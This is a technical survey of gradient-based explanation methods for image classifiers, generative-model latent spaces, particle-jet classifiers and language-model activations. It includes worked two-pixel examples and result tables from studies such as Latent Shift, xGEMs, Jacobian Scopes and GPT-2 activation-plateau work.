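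Suppose the score $x_1+10x_2$ comes from a hidden layer with activations $x_1$ and $10x_2$. If we penalise only the hidden layer's response, then $B=\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$, and the direction changes from $(1,10)$ to $(1,0.1)$. The penalty removes nearly all of the suspicious second input. It would do the same to a useful, non-robust pattern, because it depends only on how much the hidden layer responds. The slope along the new, more readable direction is 1.99, about a fifth of the maximum slope of 10.05 along the gradient. Reporting this ratio would show readers how much sensitivity a cleaned-up picture omits.

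On real photographs, the changes became concentrated on objects. The researchers turned them into maps of where the image changed and compared versions with and without the penalty on the internal activations. They measured how often a box drawn from the map missed the object, how fast the class score fell when they greyed out the highlighted pixels, how fast it recovered when they restored those pixels to a blurred image, and how often the map's highest point lay on the object:

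| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pointing accuracy (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% |

The penalty helped in every test, although the researchers based their choice of layers to penalise partly on the same images. Other methods did better on insertion and pointing, with best scores of 0.65 and 88.0%. The altered images still looked unchanged to people, so the maps show where the network is sensitive but not what kind of change it responds to.

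Mahdisoltani, Mahdisoltani and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Steerable Lens*, try to make the change itself visible. They first convert the image with a *complex steerable pyramid*, which describes it as a collection of small wave patterns at different positions, sizes and orientations. Each pattern has an amplitude $A$, which is its strength, and a phase $\Phi$, which specifies its exact position. They compute the gradient with respect to these quantities, keep the amplitudes fixed and extrapolate the change in phase:

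$$A_k=A_0,\qquad \Phi_k=\Phi_0+k\,\Delta\Phi .$$

Converting the result back for $k=1,2,3,\dots$ gives a sequence of images. Changing the phase of a wave such as $\cos(\omega x+\Phi)$ shifts it sideways without changing its amplitude, so the method can move and bend existing structures but cannot simply add faint noise to every pixel.

In a test with a known answer, a network classified whether a white disc was above, below, left or right of the centre. The sequences moved the disc towards the target side. For handwritten digits, the openings of a three gradually closed to form an eight, and the bottom of a five closed to form a six. These edits resemble those that Baehrens and colleagues obtained, but they came from the gradient of a neural network.

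The disc also became distorted as it moved. Mahdisoltani and colleagues take this as evidence that the network responds to the disc's centre of mass and ignores its outline. That may be right, but extending the phase changes far beyond a small step could distort a disc regardless of what the network responds to. They judged the sequences by eye, and the smoothness of a transformation comes partly from the pyramid as well as from the classifier. A direction that looks like noise in pixel space may still change the output more.

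*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025, revised November 2026) changes the backward pass instead of the permitted steps. For a given input, it treats the network as a matrix multiplication plus a constant (an affine operation). A *pullback* uses the transpose of that matrix to carry a neuron's preferred direction back to the input. In a plain ReLU network, this is the ordinary gradient, because each ReLU either passes a signal on unchanged or blocks it. The method can differ from the gradient by softening these on-off gates in the backward pass only, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

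The small network at the start of this report shows why softening might help. At the input $(1,0.95)$, its second hidden neuron is just below its threshold, and the gradient of the first logit is $(2,2)$. If we replace each gate in the backward pass with a logistic function, chosen here for illustration, the result is $(2.23,2.70)$, which includes a contribution from the second neuron. The gradient is still the better direction for an infinitesimal step, but for a step of 0.1 the softened direction raises the logit by 0.399, compared with 0.395 for the gradient.

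Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in several existing explanation methods and tested them on three image architectures. Pullbacks did better than gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation. Repeated pullback steps reduced the average Infidelity score by factors of 2.8 to 5.5. Infidelity measures how much the output changes predicted by an explanation differ from the actual ones. A few steps also produced sharp, recognisable changes to the image that were specific to the target class, without a separate model of what images should look like.

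These results are evidence that some of the noise in ordinary gradients comes from the abrupt gates and matters little for larger changes. But a softened pullback is not the derivative of the network's output, so it no longer gives the infinitesimal step that changes that output most.

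## Directions in the latent space of a generative model

Another way to get a readable direction from an ordinary classifier is to restrict the search to images that a second network, a *generative model*, can produce. Its *decoder* turns a list of numbers, the *code*, into an image. The decoder has learned from real images, so a small change in the code tends to change something recognisable, such as the size of a heart in an X-ray.

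An encoder first converts the input image into its latent code. A backward pass through the classifier and the decoder then gives the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the code. Moving the code along this gradient by several amounts, in both directions, and decoding each result produces a series of images, which the user inspects to see what changes.

Such a series can show features changing, whereas a map of important pixels can only highlight what is already in the image. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier could tell them apart by size instead of shape, and the series would then show the squares growing and the circles shrinking.

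### From a latent gradient to a change in the image

Let $D$ be the decoder, $z$ the code and $x=D(z)$ the decoded image. The decoder's Jacobian $J_D$ has one row per pixel and one column per number in the code. By the chain rule, the gradient of the classifier's output $f$ with respect to the code is

$$\nabla_z f(D(z))=J_D^\top\,\nabla f(x).$$

Each entry is the dot product of the pixel gradient with the change that one latent coordinate makes to the image. A small step of size $\lambda$ along the latent gradient changes the image by

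$$D\big(z+\lambda J_D^\top\nabla f\big)-D(z)\approx\lambda\,J_DJ_D^\top\,\nabla f(x),$$

and raises the output by about $\lambda\|J_D^\top\nabla f\|^2$.

Suppose images have two pixels, which are always equal in real data, so that $x_1=x_2$. A decoder with a single latent coordinate can represent these images as $D(z)=(z,z)$. If the classifier's pixel gradient is $(5,-4)$, the best step in pixel space brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which never happens in real data. The latent gradient is $5-4=1$, and the image changes by

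$$J_DJ_D^\top\nabla f=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\-4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both pixels become brighter by the same amount. The decoder can change the image only in this direction or its opposite, so the classifier determined only the sign. The slope along the decoded direction is 0.71, compared with 6.40 along the pixel gradient. The decoded change therefore shows how the classifier responds to realistic images but omits most of its sensitivity to pixel changes.

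With more latent coordinates, $J_DJ_D^\top$ gives more weight to the directions in which the decoder moves the image further. If the decoder is linear and the latent coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, this matrix is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the decoded images. The decoded change is then $\Sigma\nabla f$, which has the same direction as the covariance-weighted step described earlier. A nonlinear decoder has a similar effect, but the weights vary from image to image.

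### Latent Shift and chest X-rays

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, applied the single-gradient version to classifiers that detect disease in chest X-rays. They compute the gradient once, at the original code, and use it for the whole series:

$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda).$$

Their generative model is an autoencoder trained on four large X-ray collections. They trained it separately from the classifiers, so anyone can use the method on an existing classifier without retraining it. They played the images as a short animation. They also made a still map of the largest difference at each pixel between the shifted images and the unshifted reconstruction.

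Small steps hardly change the prediction, and large ones distort the image. The useful range varies greatly between decoders, so a search sets it separately for each image by looking for the values of $\lambda$ at which the prediction has fallen by 30% and risen by 5%. The search allows a larger fall than rise because the disease was clearest when the series of images removed it, whereas earlier methods had exaggerated it.

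The size of the code, or *bottleneck*, also affected the explanations. With a large bottleneck, the changes to the image were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. With a smaller one, changing the code seemed to control the size of the heart, but if the bottleneck was too small, details such as the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose a code of 4,608 numbers by eye, about a tenth of the 50,176 pixels that the classifier receives. Larger bottlenecks gave maps that overlapped more with experts' markings, though a plot of ten test images showed no strong trend.

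To measure this overlap, they highlighted as many pixels as the expert's marking contained, then divided the area that the two shared by the total area that they covered. The results for one classifier, with 80 images per condition, were:

| Condition | Classifier's area under the curve | Overlap, pixel gradient | Overlap, Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
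| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Mass | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Lung opacity | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Latent Shift and the pixel gradient did about equally poorly. The classifiers may rely on features outside the marked areas, or the markings may be a bad standard for explanations, and the overlap doesn't show which. Enlargement of the heart may also change its outline more than its interior, so a correct explanation need not fill an expert's box.

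The autoencoder also alters the image before anyone moves the code. Cohen and colleagues compared the classifiers' predictions for original X-rays and for reconstructions from the unchanged code. The average prediction fell by 0.12 for images with the disease and by 0.04 for those without it. For one classifier, the average prediction of effusion in images with that label fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The reconstruction evidently loses some of what the classifiers respond to, and the animation cannot show features that the decoder does not reproduce.

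### A study with two radiologists

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the method helps people judge predictions. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, each assessed 240 positive predictions, half of them false, covering the six conditions. They saw each case once with three gradient-based maps and once with the Latent Shift map and animation. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the prediction and whether the model was using the correct feature.

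Compared with the gradient-based maps, Latent Shift raised confidence in correct predictions by an average of 0.15 points ($p=0.01$). Confidence in false positives rose by 0.04 points ($p=0.57$). An explanation that exposed errors should have lowered confidence in the false positives. Cohen and colleagues took the result as a warning about overconfidence, although some of the labels may have been wrong.

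The first result is statistically significant and the second is not, but this does not establish that the method helps people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Establishing that requires comparing the two gains, which differ by 0.11 points. Each gain is an average over 240 pairs of ratings, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06. If we treat the ratings as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also measured the radiologists' confidence, not the accuracy of their diagnoses. Only the Latent Shift condition included an animation, so some of the gain may have come from the format.

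The radiologists' comments better show what the images are good for. Both preferred Latent Shift. One found it more intuitive and noticed that the model often seemed to respond to the boundary of an abnormality, or even to the opposite lung, and that it sometimes correctly predicted a mass while its explanation missed large masses. The other suspected that the model sometimes predicted pneumothorax because the image contained a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. This suspicion is useful because researchers can test it, for example by comparing predictions for patients with and without tubes. However, the same radiologist found the highlighting for pneumothorax poor with both kinds of explanation, so the suspicion can't be credited to Latent Shift alone.

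### Searching until the decision changes

A single gradient may become a poor guide once the code has moved some distance. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) recomputes the gradient after every step until the classifier assigns the desired label. Its search is like the counterfactual searches in the previous section, but it changes the code instead of the pixels. In a two-dimensional example, all the data lie on a parabola and a straight line separates the classes. The adversarial search leaves the parabola to cross the line, whereas the latent search follows the curve.

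Joshi and colleagues used the method to detect bias in classifiers of hair colour. They trained one classifier on all the photographs of black-haired and blond people in a collection of celebrity portraits, and another on only the black-haired men and blond women, so that the second could use gender as a substitute for hair colour. They then changed photographs until each classifier switched its answer, and used a third network to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It had changed in 17% of cases for the first classifier and 43% for the second. For photographs of blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%.

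Even with the first classifier, 46% of black-haired men appeared to change gender. That classifier may have learned some bias of its own from the photographs, but the generator may also have learned that blond hair usually goes with female faces, and so changed hair color and apparent gender together. A single series of images is not enough to separate these causes. Comparing two classifiers with the same generator is more informative, because the generator's learned associations affect both results.

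Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train a new generator for each classifier. They divide the range of the classifier's probability into equal intervals, and the generator receives an image's code along with the interval that the new image should reach. Training rewards three properties:

- the new image should look real;
- the classifier's output should change by the requested amount;
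- reversing the change should restore the original image.

The generator is part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). It learns to make realistic images by being trained against a second network, which learns to distinguish them from real ones.

In a test on chest X-rays, the images that raised the predicted probability of cardiomegaly had larger hearts, although the researchers had not given the generator any information about heart size. They also repeated the bias test with classifiers that detect smiles. In one classifier's training images, only men smiled. When the generator removed smiles, apparent gender changed in 35% of images for this classifier and 8% for an unbiased one. When it added smiles, the figures were 12% and 7%.

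Every new classifier needs its own generator, and GANs can be slow and difficult to train. The method finds a realistic change with the requested effect rather than computing the direction of greatest change, so the classifier may respond more strongly to another realistic change of the same size.

If only the classifier's outputs are available, one can search the latent space without gradients. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many codes and moves towards those that score best. The algorithm found images that the classifier assigned to the target class with over 95% confidence, and on average it needed fewer classifier evaluations than there are numbers in the code. It also converged faster than gradient descent, so gradients are not always an advantage when the aim is to reach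 a distant target rather than find the best small step.

### Why latent steps stay near the data

Dombrowski and colleagues worked out when a latent step avoids the off-manifold directions that dominate many pixel gradients. Their main method uses a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network whose codes have as many dimensions as the images and follow a standard normal distribution. Because the network is invertible, encoding an image loses no information. They repeatedly move the code along the gradient of $f$ with respect to the code, and to first order each step moves the image along $J_DJ_D^\top\nabla f$, as before.

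They assume that the data form a thin layer of thickness $\delta$ around a lower-dimensional surface. A well-trained flow must squeeze its bell-shaped distribution into this layer, so moving the code by one unit across the layer can move the image only about $\delta$. This factor appears twice in $J_DJ_D^\top$, once from computing the latent gradient and once from decoding the step. Their first theorem is that the matrix's components perpendicular to the surface shrink to zero as the layer becomes thinner.

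The two-pixel example shows how thin the layer needs to be. Suppose the pixels can now differ slightly, and the decoder is

$$D(z_1,z_2)=\frac{z_1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{\delta z_2}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the gradient $(5,-4)$, the slope across the layer is nine times the slope along it. With $\delta=0.1$, the decoded change is $(0.55,0.45)$, which brightens both pixels almost equally. With $\delta=0.5$, it is $(1.63,-0.63)$, and the unrealistic contrast between the pixels returns. The components of the decoded change along and across the layer are equal when $9\delta^2=1$, or $\delta=1/3$. A generative model therefore suppresses an off-manifold slope only if the layer of data is thin enough to offset the slope's steepness.

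A second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, whose codes usually have fewer dimensions than the images. It needs a stronger assumption, that the decoder can produce every point on the data surface. This assumption often fails in practice. When Dombrowski and colleagues reconstructed portraits with a GAN, one image was missing the person's arm, and detailed backgrounds changed.

One test used data on a helix in three dimensions, so the surface was known exactly. Over 1,000 searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for searches in the input space and 0.01 for searches in the latent space. With real images, the latent searches closed the top of a handwritten four to make a nine, lightened hair and enlarged hearts. They also worked for a network that counts people in a shopping mall, where raising the predicted count made pedestrians appear.

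The researchers then showed the altered mall images to a second, separately trained counting network. The two networks gave similar counts for images altered by latent search, but only the original network gave wrong counts for images altered by pixel search. This is good evidence that the latent changes were real changes to the scene, but it does not show that they explain the original network well. Someone auditing the original network may need to find a peculiarity that the second does not share, and this test would count such a finding as a failure.

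### Realistic changes that still mislead

A change can keep an image realistic and still exploit a quirk of the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that many explanation methods overlook this because they aim mainly for good image quality and small changes. If a classifier relies on the background, a crude image that reveals this is a better explanation than a beautiful one that doesn't. A larger change can also be more useful than the smallest one. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth is more informative than faint changes to unrelated pixels.

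Their method first trains a smoother copy of the classifier and uses the copy's gradients for the search, so that small local bumps have less influence. The search stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes. The method then looks for a second explanation while blocking the changes used in the first. For a classifier of blond hair, this produced two explanations, darkening the hair and adding a beard. A single direction would have shown one of them or a mixture of both.

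Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, trace the problem to the way latent searches measure distance. Powerful generators can make changes that are tiny by an unsuitable measure and flip the decision without altering anything meaningful. Their remedy uses a separate network that resists adversarial perturbations. If $h_k$ is the output of its layer $k$, the squared size of a latent step $v$ is

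$$v^\top J_D^\top\Big(\sum_k w_k\,J_{h_k}^\top J_{h_k}\Big)J_D\,v,$$

where the weights $w_k$ stop large layers from dominating. The search begins with a path from the input to a real example of the target class, shortens the path by this measure, and then pulls its end point back towards the input while keeping the target label. On three image datasets, the method did better than earlier latent searches. However, what appears in the images now depends on a third network, and a change that the robust network ignores counts as small even if people would notice it.

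Much recent work replaces the decoder with a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes several of these methods. DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer the denoising. ACE starts from an adversarial perturbation and uses the diffusion model to turn it into a more meaningful change. FastDiME saves time by estimating the clean image in one step, but errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the gradients to restrict the changes to particular regions and needs no additional training.

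*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) argues that existing diffusion methods are fragile because they depend on classifiers that work reliably on noisy images. Its method builds a classifier based on named concepts into the diffusion model, and users can switch concepts on and off. On portraits, the resulting images were closer to the originals than those from methods with separate classifiers, and they changed the decision at least as often. But the method explains the built-in classifier, so it does not solve the problem of explaining an existing one.

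In a diffusion model, even the direction of greatest change can be unrelated to the class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, studied models that generate an image to match a class label. They partly converted a photograph back into noise and computed the Jacobian of the model's internal features with respect to the resulting noisy code. Moving the code along the top right singular vectors, the directions in which the features change most, altered the decoded image's appearance but preserved its class. In a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, the angler holding it changed while the fish stayed almost the same.

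Xu and colleagues therefore remove these directions to find what is essential to a class. If the columns of $V_k$ are the top $k$ singular vectors, they replace the code $x_t$ with

$$\tilde x_t=(I-V_kV_k^\top)\,x_t .$$

The decoded images kept the object and lost much of the background. In a test with 1,000 images from 20 classes, the model's features also separated the classes better after this step than before.

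The Jacobian measured change in all the internal features, and as with other hidden layers, much of that change need not affect the class. The model also received the same class label throughout, which kept the class fixed.

### Decoding the leading direction for particle jets

If the output consists of class probabilities, one can decode the top eigenvector of the Fisher metric instead of a gradient. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) does this for a problem in particle physics. A quark or gluon produced in a collider turns into a *jet*, a narrow spray of particles, and physicists train networks to tell quark jets from gluon jets.

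The researchers started from a network that summarises each simulated jet in 64 numbers, and compressed these to a code of two. From this code, one small network predicts whether the jet came from a quark or a gluon, and a decoder $\mu$ predicts eight physical properties of the jet. They found the latent direction $v$ in which the class probabilities change most and computed how the decoded properties change along it:

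$$D_v\mu(z)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\,\mu(z+\lambda v)\Big|_{\lambda=0}=J_\mu v .$$

The answer is thus a list of changes in named quantities, which is easier to interpret than an altered image.

They first tried this on artificial images of ones and sevens that differed in the length of the top line and the tilt of the long stroke. Along the leading direction, the tilt changed most near one part of the decision boundary, and the length changed most near another. The result was less reliable far from the boundary. For most sevens, the leading direction mainly shortened the top line, but a strongly tilted seven would eventually have to rotate to become a one.

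For quark and gluon jets, the dominant property was the number of particles in the jet. This agrees with the theory, in which gluons radiate more than quarks and so produce more particles. In some regions of the latent space, how widely the jet spreads its energy mattered more, and in others, how the energy is divided among the particles. When the researchers added jets from two heavier particles, the Z boson and the top quark, the leading properties near the boundaries were measures of how many separate prongs a jet has, as physicists expect.

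This agreement suggests that the directions are physically sensible, but it does not prove that the classifier relies on these properties. The classifier receives the code, not the decoded properties. If two properties usually rise together, both will change along $v$ even if only one helps to separate the classes. Separating their effects would require varying one property while holding the other fixed.

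### How much depends on the decoder

The main objection to latent directions is that they depend on choices unrelated to the classifier. Suppose a decoder has one coordinate for heart size and another for lung brightness. Moving either by one unit changes the image by the same distance, in perpendicular directions $u$ and $w$ respectively. The classifier's slope is 3 along $u$ and 4 along $w$. The decoded change is $3u+4w$, so brightness has slightly more influence.

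Suppose a second decoder produces exactly the same images but changes heart size ten times as much per unit of its coordinate. The latent gradient becomes $(30,4)$, and decoding it multiplies the first entry by ten again, giving $300u+4w$. The explanation is now almost entirely heart size, although the classifier and the set of possible images are the same. Rescaling a coordinate multiplies its contribution to the explanation by the square of the factor.

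One reply is to fix the scale by measuring distance in the decoded image instead of in the code. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, multiply the latent gradient by the inverse of a matrix that describes how far the decoder moves its output. In the simplest case, this matrix is $J_D^\top J_D$, and the decoded change becomes

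$$J_D\,(J_D^\top J_D)^{-1}J_D^\top\,\nabla f .$$

This is the part of the pixel gradient that lies along the surface of images the decoder can produce. Both decoders in the example now give $3u+4w$. Pegios and colleagues note that the path is the same for any latent representation that generates the same distribution of data.

Their full method also uses the decoder's uncertainty to penalize steps into regions with little data. They tested it on census records, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After 150 steps, the altered records were on average 0.05 from the nearest real record, compared with 0.41 for ordinary latent steps, and nearly as many decisions had changed (97% against 99%). However, the method changes decisions more slowly. After 50 steps, it had changed only 70% of them, while ordinary steps had changed 99%.

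This correction discards useful information in a normalizing flow. There, $J_D$ is square and invertible, so the expression above reduces to $\nabla f$, the ordinary pixel gradient. The correction therefore removes the scaling that kept Dombrowski and colleagues' steps near the data. The scale of a coordinate in their flow reflects how much real images vary along it, so it is not arbitrary. It makes sense to keep the scaling if training has tied the codes to a standard distribution, as in a flow, and to correct it otherwise. The correction therefore suits the plain autoencoder in Latent Shift, which was trained only to reconstruct images accurately.

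With either choice of scale, the series cannot show features that the decoder cannot produce. In the two-pixel example with $D(z)=(z,z)$, a classifier that depends only on the difference between the pixels has a gradient proportional to $(1,-1)$. Its latent gradient is zero, so the series would show no change, even if the classifier responded steeply to a real image with unequal pixels.

Cohen and colleagues accept that the decoder limits the method, but point out that people can compare several classifiers with the same decoder. Any difference between the resulting series must come from the classifiers. In their X-rays, one classifier responded mostly to one side of an enlarged heart, and another to both sides. Such a comparison does not show whether either series is complete.

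For a single classifier, one can train several decoders and keep only the changes that recur. Kuntz and colleagues retrained their three-class model and found that the arrangement of the latent space differed every time, including the angles between the decision boundaries, but the distances that the classifier had learned stayed the same. The coordinates of a latent direction therefore have meaning only within one trained model, and comparisons between trainings have to use the decoded changes. Agreement between decoders is still weak evidence if they all lose the same detail, such as a fine line that they all blur. Comparing the classifier's outputs for the original image and its unedited reconstruction can reveal such a loss, because a large difference means that the decoder has removed or altered something the classifier responds to.

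## Directions in the activations of a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, its *embedding*. A transformer then keeps a vector called the *residual stream* at every position, which each layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one logit per token, and a softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

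A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the rescaled final vector. If the row for "tea" is $(1,0)$ and the row for "milk" is $(0,1)$, the vector $(3,1)$ gives them logits of 3 and 1. A token's logit therefore rises fastest when the vector moves in the direction of that token's row. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) warns that a single row points mostly in a direction that all the rows share. Moving in this shared direction raises every logit but barely changes the probabilities, which is the common-offset problem again. The paper therefore subtracts the average row of one group of tokens from the average row of another.

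Words cannot change by a small amount, so researchers take derivatives with respect to embeddings or activations. However, an altered vector may not correspond to any text.

### Which tokens in a prompt matter

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use these derivatives to find the tokens in a prompt that most influence a prediction. Let $x_t$ be the embedding of the token at position $t$, and let $y$ be the final rescaled vector from which the model predicts the next token. They choose a direction $v$ in which $y$ might move and score each token by

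$$\text{Influence}_t=\|v^\top J_t\|,\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}.$$

The score for each position is the length of the gradient of $\langle v,y\rangle$ with respect to the embedding at that position, and one backward pass computes the scores for all positions. The score ignores the gradient's direction, which is reasonable here because a small step in that direction would rarely reach the embedding of another word.

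The method has three versions, with different choices of $v$. *Semantic Scope* uses the unembedding row of one target token, so it measures the effect on that token's logit. *Fisher Scope* uses the top eigenvector of $W_U^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W_U$, the Fisher metric on the final vector, so it measures the effect on the whole prediction. *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of $y$, so it measures how easily a token can change the length of $y$. Making $y$ longer multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which makes the prediction more confident.

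Fisher Scope is an approximation. For small random steps in an embedding, the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence is proportional to

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\|u_i^\top J_t\|^2,$$

where $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of that Fisher metric. Fisher Scope keeps only the first term. Using 256 terms improved the results only marginally and took 256 times as many backward passes.

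In one example, Semantic Scope traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". When a model continued a chaotic series of numbers, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent values.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model must use a long context to predict the last word of a passage. The other dataset contains translations from German to English. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct token fell. A more negative result means the method found more important tokens. The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

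| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Input times gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |

The best Scope beat the best older method significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better on Gemma-3 4B's translations. Many of the margins were small, and someone with a new model won't know in advance which Scope will do best. Fisher Scope is the safest choice because its average score was better than both older methods' in 11 of the 12 combinations.

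Although neither Fisher nor Temperature Scope receives the correct token, they usually matched or beat the methods that use it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that affect the whole prediction are also the ones its likely answers depend on most. The two methods are therefore useful when there is no single correct continuation, as in translation. However, early tokens sometimes score highly because of *attention sinks*, positions that attract a lot of the model's attention whatever they contain.

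### Real and random directions in GPT-2

Besides the embeddings at the start of the network, one can change the residual stream between layers. In 2024, several researchers did this with GPT-2 to test whether the model is especially sensitive to meaningful directions. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed the activation near the start of the network, at the last token of short texts. They found that the predictions hardly changed until the vector had turned by about 40 degrees, and called this flat region an *activation plateau*.

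They then compared pushing an activation towards one from another real text with pushing it towards a random vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The push towards the real activation changed the predictions sooner. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured this difference over 1,000 prompts, moving the activation half a unit per step. The final-layer activations changed fastest after an average of 41 steps towards real activations and 52 steps towards random ones.

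This looked like a way to find a model's concepts without labelled examples. According to the theory of *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. It must then suppress the small interference between them while still responding to a real feature. The difference between two real activations should contain a limited number of features, while a random direction spreads the same length over many. Moving an activation along such a difference should therefore take it off the plateau, where the output barely changes, sooner than moving it in a random direction.

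*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) identified a flaw in the comparison. Pushing an activation towards a target moves it along the difference between the two, which also removes part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim instead pushed along the difference between two other real activations, and compared this with pushing along the difference between two covariance-matched random vectors. Over about two million tokens, the two kinds of direction had nearly the same effect. Both still had more effect than random directions that ignored the covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

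Better evidence came from a different comparison. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built directions from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", averaging the differences in activation over at least 30 pairs. They then compared pushes along one such direction with pushes along a mixture of two. If each direction alone leaves the plateau at a distance of 1, they modelled the mixtures that just leave it by

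$$|a|^p+|b|^p=1,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of the two directions. With $p=2$, only the total length matters. With a larger $p$, a mixture has to be longer than a push along either direction alone.

In Gemma-2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for directions from sentence pairs and 2.28 for directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. For three kinds of control directions, the average was between 2.03 and 2.05. One kind was the average of the differences between randomly paired activations, so it shared the statistics of real activations but had no common concept. Directions from sentence pairs also had exponents above 2 in five other models.

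The effect is consistent but small. An equal mixture must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as a single direction, or only about 6% longer for $p=2.42$. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature, because preliminary searches for high-exponent directions found some that did not behave like features. Other unsupervised searches looked for the directions of greatest downstream change and found vectors that produce a variety of interpretable behaviours.

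These results show a limit of singular vectors and the Fisher metric. Both measure the response to a step with a quadratic form (the case $p=2$), which has at most as many eigenvectors as the activation has dimensions. They therefore cannot single out a larger number of overlapping features.

A gradient measured on a plateau can badly underestimate the effect of a longer step. *Activation plateaus* (2025) gradually blended the activation at the end of one text into that of another in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs of texts, the output stayed nearly constant except in a narrow zone, where it switched. The switch became sharper with each layer. Freezing the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, removed the switch, while freezing the attention blocks had little effect. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were much larger in the narrow zone than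 on either side.

### The Jacobian lens

A gradient also describes only one text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to find directions that promote a word across many texts.

They start with the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small push there changes the final-layer vector at the same position and at every later one. For a prompt $x$, the Jacobian $J_{t\to t'}(x)$ describes the effect at position $t'$. They average these Jacobians over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in training:

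$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;t\le t'}\big[J_{t\to t'}(x)\big].$$

This gives one square matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives $W_UJ_\ell$, whose rows are the *J-lens vectors*, one for each token.

To see what a row means, let $u_k$ be the unembedding row of token $k$. A small push $\delta$ changes the final vector by $J_\ell\delta$ on average, so it changes the token's logit by

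$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_k]\approx u_k^\top J_\ell\,\delta=\langle v_k,\delta\rangle,\qquad v_k=J_\ell^\top u_k .$$

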